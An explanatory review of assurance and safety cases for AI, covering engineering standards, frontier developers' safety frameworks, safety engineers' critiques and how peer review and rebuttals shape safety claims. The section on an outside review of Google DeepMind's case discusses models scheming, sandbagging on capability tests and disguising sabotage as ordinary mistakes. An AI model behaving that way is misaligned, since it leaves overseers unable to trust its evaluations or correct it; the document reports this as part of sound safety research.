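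The change has affected the research programme that Dalrymple directs at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), he said the agency had stopped selecting a team for one part of the programme and was widening another from the control of physical systems to software and hardware in general. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, updated in May 2026, gives the rapid advance of AI as the reason and lists cybersecurity as the main application. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA's new plan, describes tools with which "fleets of AI agents" would produce formally verified work. The programme has moved towards problems for which Hatfield-Dodds also favours formal methods, though he does not think verified software can replace other work on AI safety.

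For some software, the statement to be proved is obvious. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes extracting a short program from a trained network and proving that it adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. Everyone agrees on what addition is, so the proof settles whether the program is correct, but nobody has a comparable definition of harm.

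AI can also help people choose the statement to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a draft specification, or to find cases where two drafts give different results. People then have to decide which result is right. In the traffic light example, an AI could prove the property in moments with or without the five-second pause, and both proofs would pass the checker, so somebody would still have to think of the cyclist when deciding whether to include the pause.

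## Assurance and safety cases

No single proof or test covers everything that can go wrong with a system, so the people who approve the system have to combine proofs, test results, inspections and experience. Engineers use the word "assurance" for both this work and the confidence it justifies. ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary standard for assurance, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines the term as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

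In the standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a stated time and under stated conditions. "Our model is safe" gives no property, limit, period or conditions. "For the next 12 months, in this hospital, the model will rank fewer than one adult emergency in 200 as non-urgent" lacks only a level of confidence. A note in the standard adds that assurance is by definition about a claim, so nobody can have assurance of a model in general.

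Machine learning researchers often use "assurance" more loosely, for any evaluation or monitoring of a model. A company might run a refusal benchmark before release, check a sample of conversations afterwards, and call both assurance. In the engineering sense, both could supply evidence, but somebody still has to state the claim and explain why the results support it. If a monitor flags 40 conversations a day, we can conclude little about safety until we know how many bad conversations it missed and how many would be too many.

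Governments use "assurance" for a commercial service. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says it provides "ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". It counts 524 companies in the British market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Their services include bias audits, performance tests and risk assessments. The roadmap acknowledges that the quality of these services is unclear, and that the national accreditation body has not accredited any of the organisations that issue the existing certifications. Auditors also complain that clients withhold the information they need. A hospital manager who reads that a product has "independent assurance" therefore has to ask which claim the auditor checked, because the audit may have covered only bias.

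The standard does not fit AI perfectly either. It leaves out services that a company runs continuously, and most people use language models through such services. It also defines an assurance case as a sound argument, one with valid logic and true premises. Nobody can be certain that they have met that condition, so in practice it is a goal.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. They later spread to offshore energy, military aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings. British regulators in these fields tend to set goals instead of detailed rules, and leave the company to argue that it has met them.

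*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. The claim is the statement that the author wants others to accept. The evidence, such as test results, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A usable case also needs a context, a record of doubts, and a plan for keeping it up to date.

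Suppose a hospital wants a language model to read nurses' arrival notes and sort patients into "treat now", "treat soon" and "can wait". In this example, which uses invented figures, the department sees 50,000 adults a year, of whom 1,000 need immediate treatment. The worst hazard is that the model ranks one of these 1,000 too low and nobody notices. After consulting its clinicians, the hospital decides to tolerate an average of two such cases a year.

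| Part | In the triage case |
|---|---|
| Main claim | For the next 12 months, the model and the nurses together will leave an average of at most two emergencies a year in the wrong group |
| Context | This department, adults only, one fixed version of the model, and a nurse who sees every patient |
| Sub-claims | The model ranks at most one emergency in 200 too low, and nurses correct at least four in five of those errors |
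| Evidence | The model ranked none of 600 past emergencies too low; in an exercise, nurses corrected 80 of 100 errors that the organisers had planted |
| Argument | 1,000 × 1/200 × 1/5 = 1 uncorrected error a year, half the limit |
| Doubts | Planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, and nurses may come to trust the model too much |
| Upkeep | A monthly review of corrected and missed errors, and new tests before any change of model |

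A machine learning paper about this model would probably report the 600 emergencies and might report the exercise. The 3/n rule turns the first result into an upper bound of 0.5%. Arguing that the arrangement is safe enough also requires combining the two results and comparing the total with the limit.

Engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater, because it could defeat the argument. One defeater here is that the patients whom the model ranks too low may look well, so a nurse could easily miss them too. If nurses corrected only half of the real errors, 2.5 emergencies a year would stay in the wrong group, which is over the limit. The main claim fails once the correction rate drops below 60%, so the hospital knows to measure that rate every month.

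*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording such doubts, with the reason for each one, the assumptions behind it and how it could weaken the argument. Authors who dismiss a doubt should also record why, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

A full safety case would have a branch for every hazard. A model that put everyone in the "treat now" group would never rank an emergency too low, but patients with heart attacks would wait behind patients with sprained ankles. The hospital therefore needs a second branch about patients ranked too high, and probably a third about what staff do when the model is unavailable.

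Engineers must start the case during design, revise it when something changes, and close it when the system is retired. Lee and colleagues point out that AI products often depend on a model that another company may change without notice. If the model changed in the fifth month, the hospital would have tested 600 emergencies on a model it no longer used.

### When a case becomes paperwork

Engineers have long complained about bad safety cases. In 2008 Tim Kelly, who developed one of the main notations for safety cases, warned of "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens after approval. Feakins and colleagues connect the phrase "paper safety" with Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan. The phrase describes safety cases that merely confirm what everyone has already decided.

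A safety case encourages confirmation bias, because its author begins with the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support. If nurses corrected 80 of a triage model's 100 errors, a hospital that has already paid for the model has a reason to report those 80 and not to look closely at the other 20. Nancy Leveson proposes that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, since they could hardly have written it without that understanding. A language model can now produce a coherent case that nobody understands, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time to check it.

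Barrett and colleagues suggest that whoever makes the decision should also write a short statement of how they understand the safety case, and that others should test that understanding. The tests check whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an examiner could ask the head of an emergency department what would happen if nurses corrected only half of the errors. Someone who had signed the case without understanding it would struggle to answer. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company, but they have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

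### How AI developers took up the idea

Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI in March 2024, and Marie Buhl and colleagues did the same in October. Clymer's group defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm" in a particular setting. Both groups argued for safety cases partly by pointing to their use in other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* cites both papers.

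Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made safety cases one of its research topics the same year. Researchers there and elsewhere have since published sketches of such arguments. An inability argument is that the model cannot do the harmful thing even if someone wants it to. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model even if it were able and willing to do the harmful thing.

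Developers wrote safety cases into their own rules. Google DeepMind (2025) called a safety case "an assessable argument" that the company had reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body would have to review and approve each case before general release. In September 2025 the company added systematic risk identification and explicit decisions about which risks are acceptable to its rules.

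The version now in force, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), requires a "supplemental safety case" only when a model reaches a critical capability level, the point at which it could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model that reaches a lower, "tracked" level gets an assessment of its remaining risk but does not need a safety case. If tests indicate that a model has reached neither level, the company deems the risk acceptable. The scheme therefore depends on the capability tests, and the framework acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A commentary, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

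In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic moves towards a different kind of document by promising Risk Reports, which estimate the overall level of risk and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify it. The policy also recommends that every frontier developer "make a strong argument" for safety, for instance that its models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to following all these recommendations. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever competitors did.

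In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. A later change, made in April 2026, partly meets this objection by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Outsiders can now criticise the argument, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

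Developers also judge acceptable risk differently from engineers. British safety law requires a company to reduce risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Google DeepMind also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help with few safeguards, one more model may add little harm. The owner of a chemical plant could not argue this way, because an explosion there would add to the harm from explosions elsewhere. The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse, but two developers could each cite the other's weak safeguards to excuse their own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of consistent criteria for accepting risk as an unsolved problem.

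### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They object mainly to the timing of the cases, the missing arguments and the analysis of hazards. If they are right, the record of safety cases in other industries is no longer a reason to use them for AI.

Most AI work on safety cases concerns the decision to release a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, consider a "deployment window" and set aside decisions made during training. According to Feakins and colleagues, the resulting argument is that a system is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They write that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For a language model, such decisions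 include which data to train on and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

They also found claims that rest directly on evidence. In one template for an inability argument, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is supported by test evidence, with no argument linking the two. A reader cannot see why a model that fails a set of hacking exercises would be no use to a skilled attacker with other tools.

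The objection about hazards is harder to assess. Clymer and colleagues restrict their framework to catastrophes, such as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal then becomes a hazard only when enough people might die. A standard may legitimately limit the harms it covers, as ISO 26262 does when it leaves out property damage. But hazards come before harm, and the same badly specified goal could lead to a trivial error in one setting and a disaster in another. An analysis limited to catastrophes could easily miss such a goal.

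Their own example starts from the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide this goal into two hazardous events, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons, and then look for controls during development, at release and afterwards. This is more complete than a case about release alone. However, the goal gives no probability or time period, so it is not yet a claim as the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard defines it.

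The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise could reply that the field is only a few years old, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, and that none of the listed work had gone through formal peer review. They could add that nobody has a settled list of hazards for frontier models. Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases depend on fixed specifications and known failure modes, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. This is a good reason to expect an incomplete hazard analysis, but it does not justify stopping at release, since a developer who keeps discovering new capabilities has more need to update the safety case.

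Some AI researchers do discuss the whole life cycle. Buhl and colleagues cover it briefly, and Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute include development and risk assessment. Feakins and colleagues accept this but want more detail. They also object that Hilton's group would write a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which they say breaks up a system that people should assess as a whole. This objection seems too strict, because engineers have long written cases for components as well as for whole systems. The parts need to fit together, and a case for training could be part of a larger case.

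Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects the safety case as a format. He thinks writing a case for safety makes people reason worse, and that developers should focus on gathering and publishing evidence about risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports are close to what he wants. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt has restated the old complaint about paper safety. That complaint was often justified, so he may still be right about companies under commercial pressure.

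### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

One published case has had a detailed review by outsiders. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, for example of how people oversee it.
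2. Tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The six reviewers came from safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and each worked roughly a day a week. Apart from clarifying the main claim with DeepMind at the start and letting it comment on a draft at the end, they had little contact with the company. They praised the safety case for being more open than most about its argument and some of its weaknesses.

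The reviewers found that much of the context was missing. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they supplied their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion. It did not specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. It covered "internal deployment", but this could have meant a small research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide anything or had written it as research.

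They also looked for counterexamples to the first step. The case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. But in July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

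The first loss was well above the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, though the second was below it. Both were accidents, and Google DeepMind could answer that it was concerned with sabotage. That answer would not help much, because a model could attempt sabotage by making a harmful change look like an ordinary mistake, and CrowdStrike's controls let a real mistake through.

The second step relied on tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers judged these to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked those abilities in actual use. The case had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Google DeepMind also has commercial reasons to make its models more aware of their situation, so its own progress could invalidate the case. The reviewers wanted the company to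 specify which behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

The reviewers found no hazard analysis with the safety case, no estimate of how rigorous the evidence needed to be, and nothing about the organisation that had trained and tested the model. Google DeepMind may have had such documents and not published them. The reviewers also applied the standard for a release decision to what may have been a research exercise. They wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing unique to Google DeepMind.

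Their recommendations are mostly practical. Developers should give reviewers:

- the decision that the case supports, and how long the case remains valid;
- a definition of the harm it covers;
- a description of the system, its users and the people who oversee it;
- the hazard analysis and the safety requirements that came from it;
- the remaining doubts, with reasons for accepting them.

Reviewers should work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account, so that the account does not bias them. They should also build counter-cases, which are arguments that the evidence does not justify release. If evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists and show it to trusted outsiders. Two reviewers who tried to weigh the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation found the discipline of doing so useful but the results of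 little direct use.

### Operational design domains for general-purpose models

A safety case needs a context, but a general-purpose model has almost as many contexts as users. The uncertainty about "internal deployment" is one example of this difficulty. Khlaaf suggests borrowing the operational design domain from driverless cars. A model's developer or deployer would describe the conditions it is meant for, then look for hazards within them.

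Her description has five categories. The first is the application, with 17 sample areas from law to human health. The second is the people involved, including those who supply data, those the model makes judgements about, and any human supervisor. The third is how harm could arise, such as through training data or a user interface. The fourth is protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language, and the fifth is the organisation's assets.

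For the triage model, the application is human health, the nurse is the supervisor, and the patients are the people the model assesses. The language category reveals a hazard missing from the earlier sketch. Nurses may write shorter notes about patients who speak little English, which would give the model less information about them. If few of the 600 past emergencies involved such patients, the hospital would have to test the model on that group separately.

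Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and do not approve "generic" vehicles for every purpose. Under this approach, the hospital could assess its triage system before anyone shows that the underlying model is safe for legal advice.

The method identifies what to assess but does not supply the probabilities, and Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating them is still an open problem. In her example, she rates the likelihood of biased output as "occasional", meaning between one in 1,000 and one in ten. If the hospital knew only that its model's error rate was in this range, the model could rank anywhere from one to 100 emergencies a year too low. Nurses would correct four in five of these errors, leaving between 0.2 and 20 a year, so the hospital could not tell whether it would meet its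 limit of two.

A public chatbot is a harder case because nothing keeps its users within the stated domain. A driver-assistance feature can use a map to check that the car is on a divided highway. A chatbot intended for programming would have to recognise from the words alone that a user was asking about chest pain, and then decline or send the user elsewhere. Its developer could build such a check, but would also need to show how often it fails. Declaring weapons outside the domain doesn't stop an attacker from asking about them, so a safety case about deliberate misuse has to cover everything that people can get the service to do.

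For ordinary uses, the developer and the company that deploys the model could share the work of making a safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers publish component safety cases, with claims about a model that their customers can use in their own cases. They tried this with the fictional robotics company, which wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots. Google DeepMind's case could not be reused because it relied on oversight inside Google, which the robotics company did not have.

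A component case for the triage model would have to state the model's version, the kinds of notes it covers, its error rates and the changes that would make those rates outdated. Frontier developers do not currently publish such cases. If they did, the hospital would have better evidence about the model but would still need to find out how many of its errors the nurses correct.

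## How peer review and rebuttals shape safety claims

Engineers write a safety case for someone who examines it and may reject it. Claims in machine learning papers go through peer review instead. Authors submit a paper to a conference, where usually three to five researchers review and score it. The authors then answer the reviews in a rebuttal. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. If the conference accepts the paper, the authors submit the camera-ready version, which is the text most people read.

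### A claim on its way to publication

Suppose researchers write in a paper's abstract that a robot that moves warehouse shelves has a "provably safe" controller. The paper is invented, but the rules below come from the handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences.

The paper's theorem states that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. The robot brakes when anyone comes within one metre, and needs half a second to detect the person and stop. The proof assumes that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. In half a second a walker covers at most 0.8 metres and the robot at most 0.15, so at least 5 centimetres remain between them. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that time and can reach the robot before it stops.

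Reviewers score the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, and give it an overall score from 1 to 6. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines include under quality whether the claims are "well supported". The warehouse paper does well on this criterion because its theorem is true, which a reviewer can conclude without asking whether people run in warehouses.

Authors also choose a contribution type, which is fixed after submission. If they choose "Theory", reviewers weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of earlier work, so assuming a limit on walking speed is probably acceptable if other papers have done so. If they choose "Use-Inspired", reviewers ask whether the design suits a real application, which is much closer to what a safety engineer would ask.

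Reviewers may not have checked the whole proof behind a safety claim. NeurIPS expects them to examine the core arguments of a theory paper but not every line, and authors can put proofs in supplementary material that reviewers don't have to read. A reviewer who reports a confidence of 3 out of 5 may not have checked the mathematics carefully.

Authors must also fill in a checklist, which NeurIPS (2026) supplies with its paper template. They answer yes, no or "N/A" to whether their main claims "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope", and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Under the accompanying guidelines, authors should state important assumptions in the abstract or introduction, match their claims to their results, and consider how the assumptions might fail in practice. On a strict reading, these guidelines would rule out a bare "provably safe". But authors assess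 their own papers, and the template warns that a "no" on this question "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The warehouse paper can answer "yes", point to its theorem, and mention walking speed in the introduction.

The NeurIPS code of ethics uses "safety" in something like the engineers' sense. Under the code, researchers should consider foreseeable situations in which their technology could "harm, injure or kill people". Reviewers can flag a paper for specialist ethics reviewers, who comment on it but cannot reject it. The code's safety provision does not require anyone to check an author's claim that a technology is safe.

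Now suppose a reviewer does ask what happens when someone runs. The authors simulate 1,000 encounters with runners, report that the robot touched the runner in three of them, and promise to discuss the speed limit in the final version. The reviewer raises the score from 4 to 5. NeurIPS allows new results in a response but not a revised paper, so the reviewer has seen the simulation results but not the promised discussion.

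After acceptance, NeurIPS expects authors to update the paper in response to the reviews and gives them an extra page. They may edit the title and abstract as long as the new versions do not "substantially differ" from the originals. The handbook doesn't describe any step where someone checks the final text against what the authors promised. After the reviewers have finished, the authors also write a jargon-free paragraph for the general public, where "provably safe" could easily appear without the theorem or the walking speed. A careful reader could still find the three collisions in the reviews and discussions, which NeurIPS publishes for accepted papers.

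### How an independent safety assessment differs

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires people who did not do the work to carry out a functional safety assessment before anyone is exposed to the hazard. These assessors judge from evidence whether the system achieves functional safety, and recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. They must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment. For design and development, their minimum independence depends on the safety integrity level.

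| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person or an independent department |
| 3 | An independent department or an independent organisation |
| 4 | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more independent one is appropriate if the developers have little experience with similar designs or if the design or technology is especially complex or new. Novelty is therefore a reason for stricter assessment, although conference reviewers treat it as grounds for accepting a paper.

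Conference reviewers are fairly independent. NeurIPS tries to keep people from reviewing papers by recent colleagues or co-authors, so even a minor paper usually gets reviewers from other organisations. Authors don't pay their reviewers, whereas manufacturers often pay the firms that certify their products. But conference reviewers have much less access than certifiers do. They can question the authors, but they work from nine pages and whatever supplementary material they choose to read, and they can't visit the warehouse where a robot will operate. The review also doesn't become stricter when more is at stake, since NeurIPS uses the same form for a paper on a warehouse robot as for one on a chess program.

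Conferences have good reasons not to require a hazard analysis from every theorist. Acceptance doesn't authorise anyone to use the robot a paper describes, and the requirement would block a lot of useful mathematics. The problem arises when a reader assumes that acceptance means somebody has assessed whether the robot is safe.

### Earlier complaints about names

AI researchers have complained about flattering technical names for half a century. In 1976 Drew McDermott mocked what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that. If the warehouse abstract said "provably G0034", readers would have to look up the theorem to find out what the authors had proved.

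*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes three ways of misusing language. Authors may give a technical term a suggestive everyday name, use an established technical term loosely, or use "suitcase words" that combine several meanings. Calling a robot "safe" because its average cost stays below 25 is an example of a suggestive name, and "AI safety" has become a suitcase word.

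The closest parallel in Lipton and Steinhardt's work is research on fairness, where authors borrowed legal terms such as "disparate impact" for simple statistics about a model's predictions. They say this confused researchers and misled policymakers about how easily developers could build ethical requirements into a system. They add that redefining an unsolved task as something easier can hide a lack of progress.

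In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complain of "mathiness", mathematics that impresses readers more than it informs them. An experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper of his needed more equations, as a realistic comment on how reviewing works. One of their examples is the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Its convergence theorem covered simpler problems than the paper was mainly about, and other researchers later found the proof to be wrong. A theorem in a safety paper can also be too narrow, if it assumes a simpler world than the one in which the robot works.

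Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers are more easily fooled by such theorems and more likely to let misused language pass, while overworked reviewers miss problems or reward papers that fit a formula. They call this speculation and give examples, several from their own papers, rather than counts. The growth they worried about has continued. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose from 490 in 2017 to 11,672 in 2025, and the number of area chairs rose from 31 to 823, according to Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*. That is about 14 papers per chair, slightly fewer than in 2017, so the harder problem may have been finding hundreds of experienced chairs.

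### Measuring overstatement

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far authors' claims go beyond their evidence. They had eight language models extract 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. For each claim, the models found the relevant passages, tables and figures in the paper, then scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), both with and without the paper's reviews.

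Two researchers with PhD-level training checked the scores by rating 30 claims each. The automatic and human ratings agreed at 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is respectable for a matter of judgement, but it is based on very few claims. James and colleagues also used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, which excludes papers that reviewers disagreed about. They were testing whether a model can learn to detect overstatement, not measuring how common it is.

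They also reworded a claim in a paper that one of them had co-written, while keeping the evidence the same. The paper describes how a model's internal representations of sentences move during training.

| Wording | Score |
|---|---|
| "We formally prove" that the representations converge at one point | 0.85 |
| The analyses "indicate a consistent inward movement" that "clarifies" neglected regions | 0.6 |
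| "We find" that they move towards the point, with more areas now better defined | 0.2 |
| The observations "suggest" that this movement is one of several at work | 0.1 |

The phrase "formally prove" deserved its high score because the evidence contained no proof. The warehouse paper does contain a proof, so a model that compared its abstract only with the rest of the paper might well find "provably safe" well supported. James and colleagues measure whether a claim matches the evidence in the same paper, so they can't detect that a certification engineer would understand the claim differently.

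Adding the reviews raised the scores by only 0.028 on average. We might expect a larger effect if reviewers often objected to inflated wording, though the models may have detected the same problems without the reviews.

A reviewer may simply not raise the issue. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, analysed an experiment from 2021 in which NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the distinct issues that a large pool of reviewers would eventually raise. Only a third of the reviewers' points also came up in the other committee. If the meaning of "safe" were as easy to notice as the average issue, the chance that at least one of four reviewers mentioned it would be

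1 − (1 − 0.064)⁴ ≈ 0.23.

The real chance could be much higher or lower. A reviewer who works on safe reinforcement learning may be too used to the usual definition to question it, while one with an engineering background might object at once.

### What happens to scores after a rebuttal

ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview, but a reviewer's revised score overwrites the old one. For *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues therefore saved the scores before and after the rebuttals. In 2025, reviewers left 75% of scores unchanged, raised 23% and lowered 1%. Because most papers have four reviews, about half still ended with a higher average.

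| Average score after the rebuttal | Papers | Average before | Average after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 5,807 | 5.21 | 5.97 | 55.7% |
| Unchanged | 5,247 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 7.8% |
| Lowered | 377 | 4.88 | 4.41 | 8.0% |

Rebuttals explain only part of the large gap in acceptance. The papers whose scores rose had started almost a point higher than those whose scores stayed the same, so many were already close to acceptance. The most common change was from 5 to 6. ICLR accepts roughly 30% of papers, and Kargaran and colleagues estimate that nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards. A good rebuttal can therefore greatly improve a borderline paper's chances.

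A reviewer's initial score and the other reviewers' scores were the best predictors of a change in that reviewer's score. Among the things authors can control, clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher scores, while vague or generic defences were not. This doesn't prove that the evidence changed the reviewers' minds, because language models classified the rebuttals and a strong paper is easier to defend with evidence.

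*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) gives experimental evidence that reviewers can respond to new results. In the study, 108 computer science researchers reviewed a fake paper. One group saw a chart in which the proposed method improved ratings by only 0.02 on a five-point scale. They were then told that a technical fault had frozen the chart, and saw the full animation, which showed an improvement of about 0.4. Their revised scores did not differ significantly from those of a group that had seen the full animation from the start. The study found no sign of a strong tendency to stick to first impressions, though it was too small to rule out a slight one.

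The researchers designed the experiment so that the fault was nobody's mistake and reviewers would have no error to penalise the authors for. Authors who replace "provably safe" with a narrower claim do admit an error, so we can't tell from the experiment how reviewers would react to that.

### Promises that never reach the final text

Authors also use rebuttals to promise changes. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used language models to extract 84,739 promises from the rebuttals of 7,192 ICLR 2025 papers, nearly 12 per paper, and to check each one against the final version. They found that about 24% were unfulfilled. The figure was 27% at EMNLP 2024, a language processing conference where authors made about four promises per paper.

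| Unfulfilled promises | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments or comparisons | 28.1% | 31.5% |
| Discussion or limitations | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Figures or examples | 13.6% | 11.6% |
| Concepts or definitions | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Theory or proofs | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| Everything else | 31.0% | 30.6% |

Promises about limitations and definitions are the most relevant to a safety claim. Together they make up about a quarter of the unfulfilled promises at ICLR, or roughly 5,000. Chen and Gurevych rate both types as important and easy to fulfil. They suggest that authors may leave out limitations to save space or to avoid drawing attention to weaknesses. They also warn against assuming bad faith, since authors have little time after acceptance and a promised experiment may prove uninformative.

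The table shows each type of promise as a percentage of all broken promises. Experiments come first partly because authors promise them most often, so the table doesn't show whether authors are more likely to break a promise to run an experiment than a promise to define a term.

The labels are also uncertain. Human judges accepted only 73% of the reference answers that other annotators had given, so even people often disagree about whether an author made or kept a promise. If the models mislabelled 10% of kept promises as broken and 10% of broken ones as kept, the true share of broken promises would be about 18% instead of 24%. If both error rates were 20%, it would be about 7%.

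ICLR accepted around 3,700 papers in 2025, about half the number in the study, so the sample seems to include rejected papers. These have no camera-ready version, and their authors had less reason to finish the changes. The EMNLP sample contains only accepted papers and gives a similar figure, so rejected papers are probably not the whole explanation.

### Do rebuttals favour experiments over narrower wording?

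When a reviewer says that the evidence does not support a claim, the authors can add evidence or weaken the claim. The results so far suggest that adding evidence works better. At ICLR, evidence-backed replies accompanied higher scores, and in the frozen-chart experiment a better result was enough to raise scores. Kargaran and colleagues also found that reviewers praise highly rated papers for their novelty and sound methods. A new experiment makes a paper's contribution appear larger, while narrower wording seems to make it smaller.

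The conference rules may have the same effect. NeurIPS authors can report a new result in full in the rebuttal but can only promise new wording, whereas ICLR authors can upload a revised paper during the discussion. In 2025, ICLR's decisions also followed average scores more closely than Yang and colleagues had expected from earlier years, which gives authors more reason to do whatever raises their scores.

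This argument is plausible, but none of the studies tests it directly. Kargaran and colleagues don't compare authors who narrowed a claim with authors who added experiments. "Evidence-backed clarification" could include pointing out a definition that the reviewer missed. Rebuttals may contain many experiments simply because reviewers ask for them. A small wording change might also not count as a promise, because an author can just agree with the reviewer and make it. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations, and some reviewers surely do.

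The studies cover thousands of papers on every subject and don't separate safety terms from other claims. Reviewers may treat "safe" more strictly than "efficient" because the stakes are higher, or less strictly because a subfield has its own definition.

Researchers could use public records to study how safety claims change during review, and whether scores rise more often after an added experiment or after a narrower claim. ICLR keeps earlier versions of abstracts and papers, and Paper Copilot has the earlier scores. Researchers could collect the papers with "safe" or "guarantee" in the abstract, find the reviews that challenged the word, read the authors' replies, and compare the submitted and final abstracts. They would have to compare score changes among papers with similar initial scores, because borderline papers gain most from any kind of rebuttal.

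### Possible remedies

Chen and Gurevych propose that a language model compile a list of the promises authors have made and give it to them when they submit the camera-ready version. Authors could mark an item as done, no longer applicable or wrongly detected. Chen and Gurevych estimate that this would cost about three cents per EMNLP paper. In the warehouse example, the list would remind the authors to discuss running. It would not affect "provably safe" in the abstract, because nobody asked them to change it and they never promised to.

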